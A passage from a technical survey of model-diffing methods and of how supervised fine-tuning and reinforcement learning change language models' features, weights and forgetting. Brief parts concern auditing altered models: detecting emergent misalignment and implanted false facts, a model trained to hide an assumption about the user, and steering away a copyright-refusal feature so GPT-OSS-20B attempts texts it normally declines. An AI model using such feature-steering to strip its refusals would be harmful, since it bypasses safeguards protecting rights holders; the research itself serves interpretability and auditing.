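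Mixing in other data removed most of the signal. With one ordinary document added for every fine-tuning document, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified even the general subject. The models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop in signal. Broad chat training left little or no trace in the average difference.

The strength of these traces therefore depends heavily on the composition of the dataset, and a clear trace after SFT on narrow data wouldn't show that SFT generally tends to leave one. The Delta-Crosscoder results have the same problem because they come from the same kinds of altered model. When Kassem and colleagues had a language model grade the evidence from both methods, the scores were similar for emergent misalignment and false facts, but the simple differences scored higher on the preference for cats. Crosscoders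 have a clearer advantage after broad training. The BatchTopK crosscoder found many interpretable changes from chat training in Gemma 2, where a single average difference would reveal little.

### Models from different families

Researchers can't directly subtract one model's activations from those of an unrelated model, because the two may have different numbers of neurons and represent the same concept with different directions. A crosscoder can still compare them, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply one to models with different architectures. They divide the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model. A reserved feature's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at exactly zero, so the feature doesn't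 have to help reconstruct both models' activations.

One comparison paired Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and another paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the effect of steering with some of the features found in only one model of a pair.

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers |
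| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal over copyright | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Attempts texts that it would normally decline to reproduce |
| DeepSeek model | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. Subtracting it removes the refusal, but the model still lacks accurate knowledge of the protected text and mostly makes it up. The DeepSeek result does not independently confirm the Qwen result, because one model builds on the other.

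To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to translate the feature's direction, then steered the second model with the result. A language model rated the similarity of the two models' responses from 1 to 5. All the features in the table received the lowest rating. In another test, on 30 prompts, steering with the American feature changed Llama's answers but not Qwen's, and steering with the Chinese Communist Party feature changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's.

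An "exclusive" feature here is one with no matching direction in the other model, though that model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can describe the party's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features in the reserved parts of the dictionary didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In simulated data with known answers, reserving features found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false ones. They therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which researchers should then test by steering and by ordinary evaluations.

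These comparisons do little to explain where a feature comes from. Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, training data and every stage of training, and any of these could have produced the political features. Crosscoder studies that compare SFT and RL fine-tunes of the same base model come closer to isolating the algorithm's effect.

### Seed variance in the tools

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, but which features it learns depends partly on its random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs three times on Llama and Qwen. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American feature and more specific features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in it.

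Paulo and Belrose measured this kind of instability in ordinary autoencoders trained with different random seeds. They matched the features of two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoders' directions and once with the decoders', and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Pythia 160M is a much smaller model than Llama 3 8B, and its dictionaries were smaller too. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise.

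Larger dictionaries learned less consistent features across seeds, and autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active were less consistent than those trained with the sparsity penalty above. BatchTopK uses a similar rule, which suggests that using it to avoid falsely exclusive features could make the list of features less repeatable. No one seems to have measured this trade-off directly in crosscoders.

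More training data helps make a sparse autoencoder's features repeatable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference dictionary, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations accurately before its individual features become repeatable, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same differences between models. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and others suggesting that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do recur across seeds. If so, groups of related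 features may be more reliable to compare than single features.

### Asking a language model to compare outputs

An approach that takes much less compute is to give two models the same prompts and ask a third to describe how their responses differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 real user prompts in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The third model listed the differences for each prompt, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had the model summarize each group as a hypothesis. They compared this with a method that runs both models' responses through a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that appear more often in one model's responses than in the other's.

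On 500 new prompts, the hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate, but the simple method usually described behaviour at a more useful level. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older version's. Only the simple method detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

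Both methods failed on a model trained to assume, without ever saying so, that the user is a woman. No comparison of its responses could have revealed the assumption, but Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations might have. Their autoencoder also used only the responses, so the fact that it did no better or worse than the simple method doesn't mean that crosscoders add nothing. GPT-5 succeeded 91% of the time with activation differences and 39% with questions alone, which is better evidence of what internal access can add, though the models in that test had unusually strong traces.

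*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, which can reveal a preference too weak to show in the finished text. The paper uses the benchmark and automated investigator that Minder and colleagues built for activation differences, and reports success on harder cases where earlier methods fail. The method needs no dictionary, so its results don't depend on an autoencoder's seed. But a change in token scores only shows what a model has become more likely to write, without identifying the internal feature responsible.

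## Internal changes under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

To find out what SFT and RL each change inside a language model, researchers train one copy of a base model with each method and compare both copies with the original.

### The two losses

Let π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives response *y* to prompt *x*. SFT takes prompts and example responses from a fixed dataset *D* and minimizes

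*L*<sub>SFT</sub> = −E<sub>(*x*,*y*)∼*D*</sub> [log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of RL for language models, take only the prompts from the dataset. The model writes the responses, and the loss is

*L*<sub>PG</sub> = −E<sub>*x*∼*D*, *y*∼π<sub>θ</sub></sub> [*A*(*x*, *y*) log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

The advantage *A* measures how much better a response is than the model's typical response to the same prompt. GRPO, a common algorithm for training on mathematics, computes *A* by sampling a group of responses, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct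 or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

SFT usually trains a model on responses it didn't write, and the loss only raises their probability. RL trains the model on its own responses, and the loss also lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Lowering these probabilities can matter a great deal. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe work in which penalizing wrong answers alone often matched or beat ordinary RL.

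The source of the training text affects how far training can move a model from its existing behaviour. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward of 1/π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) for reproducing the example exactly and zero for anything else. If the model would write the example once in a thousand tries, the reward is 1,000, which makes up for its rarity. With an ordinary reward of 1, the example would have little influence because it would rarely appear among the samples. SFT can therefore teach a model to write text it would almost never have produced, while RL mostly adjusts how often the model does things it already does.

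### Features during training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with both methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used responses with written-out reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on one mathematics test and four tests of other knowledge.

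| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

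SFT and RL both improved mathematics scores, but SFT often lowered scores on other tasks, while RL usually raised them. The largest gain outside mathematics came on CommonsenseQA, where the 4B base model had scored no better than guessing among the five options, even though it did well on SciQ. RL may therefore have taught it to answer in the expected form rather than improving its common sense. The 7B base model already did well on CommonsenseQA, and RL lowered its score slightly.

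Shi and colleagues compared the models' features by training one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and RL models, using activations from the middle layer. In both, most features were shared, with relative norms near 0.5. After SFT, many features had relative norms above 0.8, and a noticeable number had relative norms close to 0, meaning they were specific to the base model. After RL, few features were near either extreme. The researchers found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

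Two separate crosscoders can't show whether the SFT and RL models have a new feature in common, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. Shi and colleagues therefore also trained a single crosscoder on all three models. For each feature *k*, they computed a model attribution score, which extends the relative norm to three models:

MAS<sub>*i*</sub> = ‖*d*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*i*</sup>‖<sub>1</sub> / (‖*d*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>base</sup>‖<sub>1</sub> + ‖*d*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>SFT</sup>‖<sub>1</sub> + ‖*d*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>RL</sup>‖<sub>1</sub>),

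where ‖·‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature with norms of 1, 4 and 1 has scores of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, so it belongs mainly to the SFT model. A fully shared feature scores 0.33 for each model. Many features had high scores for the SFT model and far fewer had high scores for the RL model.

Some of the apparently exclusive features may be shared, because these crosscoders use the sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues found can make a shared feature look specific to one model. The choice of text may also favour SFT. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which is probably closer to the reasoning the SFT model learned to imitate than to what the RL model writes. Features for that style would then be active often enough to be included in the dictionary.

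Shi and colleagues also saved each model at five points during training, trained a crosscoder on each saved version paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms. Under SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early in training to the end. Under RL, consecutive lists shared almost no features until late in training. The researchers conclude that SFT quickly forms a fairly fixed set of specialized features, while RL keeps changing which features matter.

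The conclusion about RL is less secure than the one about SFT. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they matched features across the five separately trained crosscoders. Even with perfect matching, if most relative norms are close to 0.5, tiny differences between crosscoder runs can change which features make the top 50 when the model has hardly changed. Training several crosscoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint would show how much the list varies between runs.

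### The features said to control generalization

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was at the last token in the RL model than in the base model, and kept the features whose increase was at least 20% of the largest. Fifty features met this threshold on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

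They tested these features in two ways, setting them to zero in the RL model and to a high fixed value of 3.0 in the base model. They also ran both tests on LogiQA and PIQA, which they had not used to select the features. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Zeroed in 4B RL | Zeroed in 7B RL | Amplified in 4B base | Amplified in 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
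| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

These numbers are weaker causal evidence than they appear, because every intervention used only questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had passed. The RL model's accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall, while the base model's started at 0% and could only rise.

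Any disturbance that changes some answers would produce the same pattern. PIQA has two options per question, so whenever an intervention changes the base model's wrong answer, the new answer is correct. On LogiQA, which has four options, a base model that guessed at random would appear to gain 25 points, slightly more than either model gained. Some gains are well above what guessing would produce, especially the 55.6 points on SciQ, so the features may do more than add noise.

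A control with random features would help settle this, but Shi and colleagues report none. They could zero or amplify 50 random features that are about as active as the selected ones and see whether the scores change less. They could also run the interventions on every question in each test to see whether amplification turns the base model's correct answers into wrong ones.

Even with such controls, the features might have a narrower role than their name suggests. All five selection tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers measured activity at the last token. Features that help a model choose among listed options would therefore pass all five tests and transfer to LogiQA and PIQA, which are also multiple-choice. Shi and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that the base model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Their interpretation is compatible with this narrower explanation.

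### How far the activations move

The mathematics problems came from an earlier comparison of SFT and RL, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* In that paper, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used the problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base with RL, with SFT on long reasoning from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, and with SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers without that mode. They measured representation drift, or how far the model's activations move during fine-tuning. They projected each layer's activations onto two principal components, averaged the positions over inputs and then over layers, and computed the distance between the averages before and after training.

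| Model | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, non-reasoning tasks | Score, non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | 45.7% |
| SFT, thinking mode | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, no thinking mode | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

RL caused the least drift in every column. Huan and colleagues suggest that drift explains why SFT models lose general abilities, but the results on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions, don't fit this explanation well. The thinking-mode SFT model drifted about as far as the RL model, but lost more than half of its score while the RL model improved. The other SFT model drifted three times as far and lost less. An average position in two dimensions evidently leaves out much of what determines performance.

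Huan and colleagues found a clearer contrast in the text the models wrote. For each token a fine-tuned model wrote, they checked how highly the base model ranked that token at the same point. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL model wrote 14 tokens whose rank had shifted, and the SFT model wrote 158. The SFT model's shifted tokens included "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong to the reasoning it had learned to imitate rather than to the email. Longer responses leave more room for shifted tokens, so the counts may exaggerate the contrast.

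The apparent size of SFT's effect depends on how it is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The activations before and after training always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. For the model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the similarity of the feature activations in a late layer was only 0.557. Part of this drop may come from the autoencoder, because a slight change in the activations can switch off a feature that was just above its threshold.

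The amount of change also depends on the layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 for most of the network and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the end. Shi and colleagues applied their crosscoders only to the middle layer, so they may have missed the largest changes.

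RL can also change a network mainly near its output. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe the activations for a concept, such as "minute" in mathematics problems, by their average direction, their greatest angular distance from it, and their range of lengths. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, with the RL algorithm PPO to answer questions about pictures. The average directions barely moved except in the last layer, where they turned by about 13 degrees.

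In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 school mathematics problems. Most of the 18 concepts they tracked hardly changed. The clearest exception was "minute", whose spread in a late layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594. This measure is fragile because it depends on the single most distant example. Training was brief and raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%. They contrast these small, local changes with the broad changes from training CLIP from scratch. That comparison doesn't show that RL changes concepts less than SFT does, because training from scratch is a much larger intervention than SFT.

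### Which weights change

SFT and RL also differ in how many weights they change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. After RL or preference optimization, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

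The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. They were few, but the updates they formed had nearly full rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from the strongest single component of the update, even though that component doesn't dominate the update numerically.

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models matched or beat the original ones on every test, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after the first training run. When they changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

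Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a weight *w* has to move by roughly |*w*|/256 before its stored value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At their learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about that rate per step, so the stored value of this weight changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. They found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same.

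A fixed threshold is a poor test of whether a weight has changed, because the rounding step depends on the size of the weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a relative threshold instead. They found that between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with between 0.6% and 18.8% after SFT. For two of the models that Huan and colleagues trained, the figures were 68.3% after RL and 18.8% after SFT. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity in the weight updates disappeared.

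They argue that rounding exposes a pattern in the updates but doesn't cause it. Five RL runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. RL also largely preserved the singular values of the weight matrices and avoided the weights that contribute most to the matrices' strongest components, while SFT concentrated its changes on those weights. *ISO* (2026) likewise finds that the singular values stay close to those of the base model. Rounding could explain some of the overlap, since small weights need smaller updates to register a change in every run. Runs can also change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the directions of the updates differ across RL models, while SFT models share update directions.

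### Where the measurements agree

In the experiments that trained the same base model with SFT and with RL, RL changed the model less by every measure: the number of specialized features, activation drift, shifts in token ranks and the share of weights changed. Only the interventions by Shi and colleagues support the further claim that a few features control generalization.

The measurements are not fully independent. Shi and colleagues used the same problems as Huan and colleagues, and Qwen3-32B wrote the SFT responses in both studies. Shi and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, which is 50 times lower, while RL made only about twice as many updates. By the rounding rule above, a weight of 0.02 needs about two steps in the same direction to change visibly under SFT and nearly 80 under RL. Slower training alone could produce fewer specialized features,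 less drift and sparser updates.

Low learning rates are common in RL because higher ones can make training unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky found that their GRPO training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. The smaller changes are therefore typical of RL in practice, even if the loss function doesn't cause them.

Experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues provide some evidence that the sparsity of a weight update depends more on where the training text comes from than on whether the loss makes bad responses less likely. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many responses and then trains by SFT on the good ones, so it learns from its own text without being trained against the bad responses. This left about 91% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, as sparse an update as many RL runs produce. DPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of better and worse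 responses, does train against the worse ones, but it left less than 8% of the weights unchanged when the pairs came from unfamiliar text. However, these runs used different models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the learning rate.

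## Whether the algorithm or the training data causes the difference

SFT and RL usually train a model on different text, so a difference between the resulting models may come from the text rather than the loss. As a sign of this, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own good responses left about as many weights unchanged as RL often does. Other experiments vary the text and the loss separately.

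### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that the algorithm causes the difference. One of its two tasks is GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine four cards by arithmetic to reach a target, usually 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task, V-IRL, is navigation in a real-world environment. In both tasks, RL's gains carried over to unseen rules and to visual changes, while SFT's did not. Chu and colleagues ran SFT before RL, because RL worked only once the model's output format was stable, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

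Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to the card game, and it solved 71% of ordinary hands but none when face cards counted as 5. After a few steps of SFT followed by RL, the same model solved 92% of ordinary hands and 87% when face cards counted as 5.

The debate concerns transfer, which is how well a model applies what it has learned to new problems, and retention, which is how well it keeps the abilities it had before fine-tuning. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Losing earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

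### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the most detailed explanation of forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. RL rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

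They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining the old ones. As RL improved performance on the new task, performance on the old ones hardly changed. SFT models that did about as well on the new task became substantially worse at the old ones. The language models' learning rates were 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL. Because these ranges overlap, slower training is less likely here to be the reason RL caused less forgetting than it is in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where RL's learning rate was 50 times lower.

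Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to KL divergence, which for two distributions *P* and *Q* is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. "RL's Razor" is the principle that, among the many good solutions a new task usually has, RL is biased towards those closest to the base model in KL divergence. SFT instead moves the model towards whatever distribution its examples come from.

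Suppose a network is shown a picture of an even digit and has to answer with any even digit. For one picture, the base network gives probability 0.6 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.3 to odd digits. The table compares three policies that are always correct.

| Policy | "2" | "4" | Odd digits | KL(new‖base), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Base, renormalized over even digits | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.36 |
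| Always "2" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Renormalizing divides both even probabilities by their total, 0.7, so the divergence is log(1/0.7) = 0.36. If the SFT examples label every such picture "4", reaching the same accuracy requires a divergence more than six times as large.

RL tends towards the renormalized policy because it samples from the model. Sampling answers from the base network and keeping only the correct ones gives exactly the renormalized probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always correct has a smaller KL(new‖base). For any distribution *q* over the correct answers *S*,

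KL(*q*‖*p*) = KL(*q*‖*p*<sub>*S*</sub>) − log *p*(*S*),

where *p* is the base policy and *p*<sub>*S*</sub> is its renormalized version. The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the minimum is at *q* = *p*<sub>*S*</sub>. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a policy-gradient step moves the model towards this filtered version of its current output. Repeating the process leads to the correct policy closest to the starting point.

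The proof assumes that each update comes close to matching the filtered distribution, and that the policies the model can express form an exponential family. Neural networks generally don't meet the second assumption, and small gradient steps can violate the first. In the example, a plain policy-gradient step raises the score for "2" six times as much as the score for "4", because the network samples "2" six times as often. The network would therefore end up somewhere between the renormalized policy and always answering "2". Its distance from the base would still be between 0.36 and 0.51 nats, far less than if it always answered "4".

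### The forgetting law

To measure the link between KL divergence and forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network and a task like the one in the example. They pretrained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits, counting any answer with the same parity as the pictured digit as correct, and tested whether it could still recognise clothing. In one version of SFT, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. They collected about 500 results for each method, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

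When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence from the base network, measured on the new task, networks trained with RL and with both versions of SFT fell on the same curve. The table shows how well a quadratic function of each quantity fit the forgetting data, where an *R*² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Change between base and fine-tuned network | *R*² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) | 0.93 |
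| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

In the language models, the fit for KL(base‖new) was weaker, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

The law and the theorem use opposite directions of KL divergence. The theorem's KL(new‖base) averages over the new model's answers, and is large if the new model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave. The law's KL(base‖new) averages over the base model's answers, and is large if the new model has nearly stopped giving some of them. For every perfect policy in the example, KL(base‖new) is infinite, because the base network gives odd digits a probability of 0.3 and the new policy gives them zero.

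A real network never gives odd digits a probability of exactly zero. If it keeps 1% on odd digits and otherwise matches the renormalized policy, KL(base‖new) is 0.78. If it gives 98% to "4", 1% to "2" and 1% to odd digits, KL(base‖new) is 3.25, so both directions of KL rank the two policies the same way. But the law's measure also depends on how much probability the network still gives to wrong answers. Lowering the 1% on odd digits to 0.1% raises the first value from 0.78 to 1.46, although the balance between "2" and "4" hasn't changed. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the law, even though the two directions gave similar fits in the toy task.

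In a more direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed only the labels. For each picture, they computed the ideal label distribution, which is the base network's probabilities renormalized over the correct digits. A network trained by SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained by RL. They also trained a network by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the two matched within noise on both the new task and the old one. So in the toy task, SFT forgets no more than RL if its labels come from the right distribution.

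The law has at least one counterexample. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model retained more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, even though its outputs had the larger KL divergence. The paper suggests that RL can change a model's outputs greatly while preserving the internal computation behind its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also do not explain why a shift on the new task should worsen performance on old ones.

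### Own responses or negative examples

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses, and it usually also lowers the probability of wrong ones. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) attributes RL's advantage to these negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation against their own by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives.

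| Objective | Trains on the model's own responses | Trains against wrong responses | Trade-off between learning and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Better |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Yes | No | Better, similar to GRPO |
| SFT | No | No | Worse |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Worse, similar to SFT |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it is the same as sampling responses from the current model and applying the SFT loss to the correct ones. Its success shows that RL doesn't need negative examples to limit forgetting, at least on this task. The SimPO result is weaker evidence that negative examples don't help, because another model wrote the wrong responses. Training on its own wrong responses might affect a model differently.

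Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) also conclude that most of RL's advantage comes from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. SFT caused more forgetting than RL across the models and tasks. Removing the penalty that keeps the RL-trained model close to the base model made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

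In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, whether RL or SFT forgot more depended on whether the model had one bell curve or two. SFT minimizes KL(ideal‖model), which penalizes a model for missing anything the ideal policy does. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖ideal), which lets a model concentrate on one good option and so might lead it to drop old abilities. The simulated ideal policy had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, RL lost more of the old curve than SFT did (0.70 compared with 0.64) for the same gain on the new task. When the model had two curves, RL moved one towards the new task and left the other almost intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old curve. A language model with many separate abilities is probably more like the second case.

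One result from Chen and colleagues seems to conflict with RL's Razor. If filtering the base model's responses gives the correct policy closest to the base model, SFT on those responses should cause very little forgetting. But when they tried this, SFT caused much more forgetting than RL for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then performed worse on the new task, even with more training.

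A possible explanation is that the dataset contained only a limited sample of the base model's responses. If the one sampled label for a picture is "2", repeated training on it pushes the network towards always answering "2" rather than towards the renormalized mixture. The problem is worse for long responses, because each one is a tiny fraction of what the model might have written. Forgetting fell substantially when the researchers sampled new responses at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training problems), or when they used responses produced during RL, so responses don't have to be fresh at every step to reduce forgetting.

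Forgetting also depends on how well the teacher's style suits the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used responses from Qwen3-32B to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The Gemma model forgot across a much broader range of tests, while the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The paper attributes the Gemma model's broader forgetting to its poorer match with the teacher, but the students' earlier training also differed, because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions.

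### Changing the SFT data

The training data may also cause the failures to transfer. Lin and colleagues noticed that the standard experiments use the same instructions in every training example, so a model can ignore them without raising its loss. They studied this in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt replaced these words with numbers, the SFT models failed every time.

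To test whether the models had forgotten how to solve the puzzles, the researchers asked for numbers but counted only the original words as correct. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 93% of cases, nearly as often as on ordinary puzzles. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instructions.

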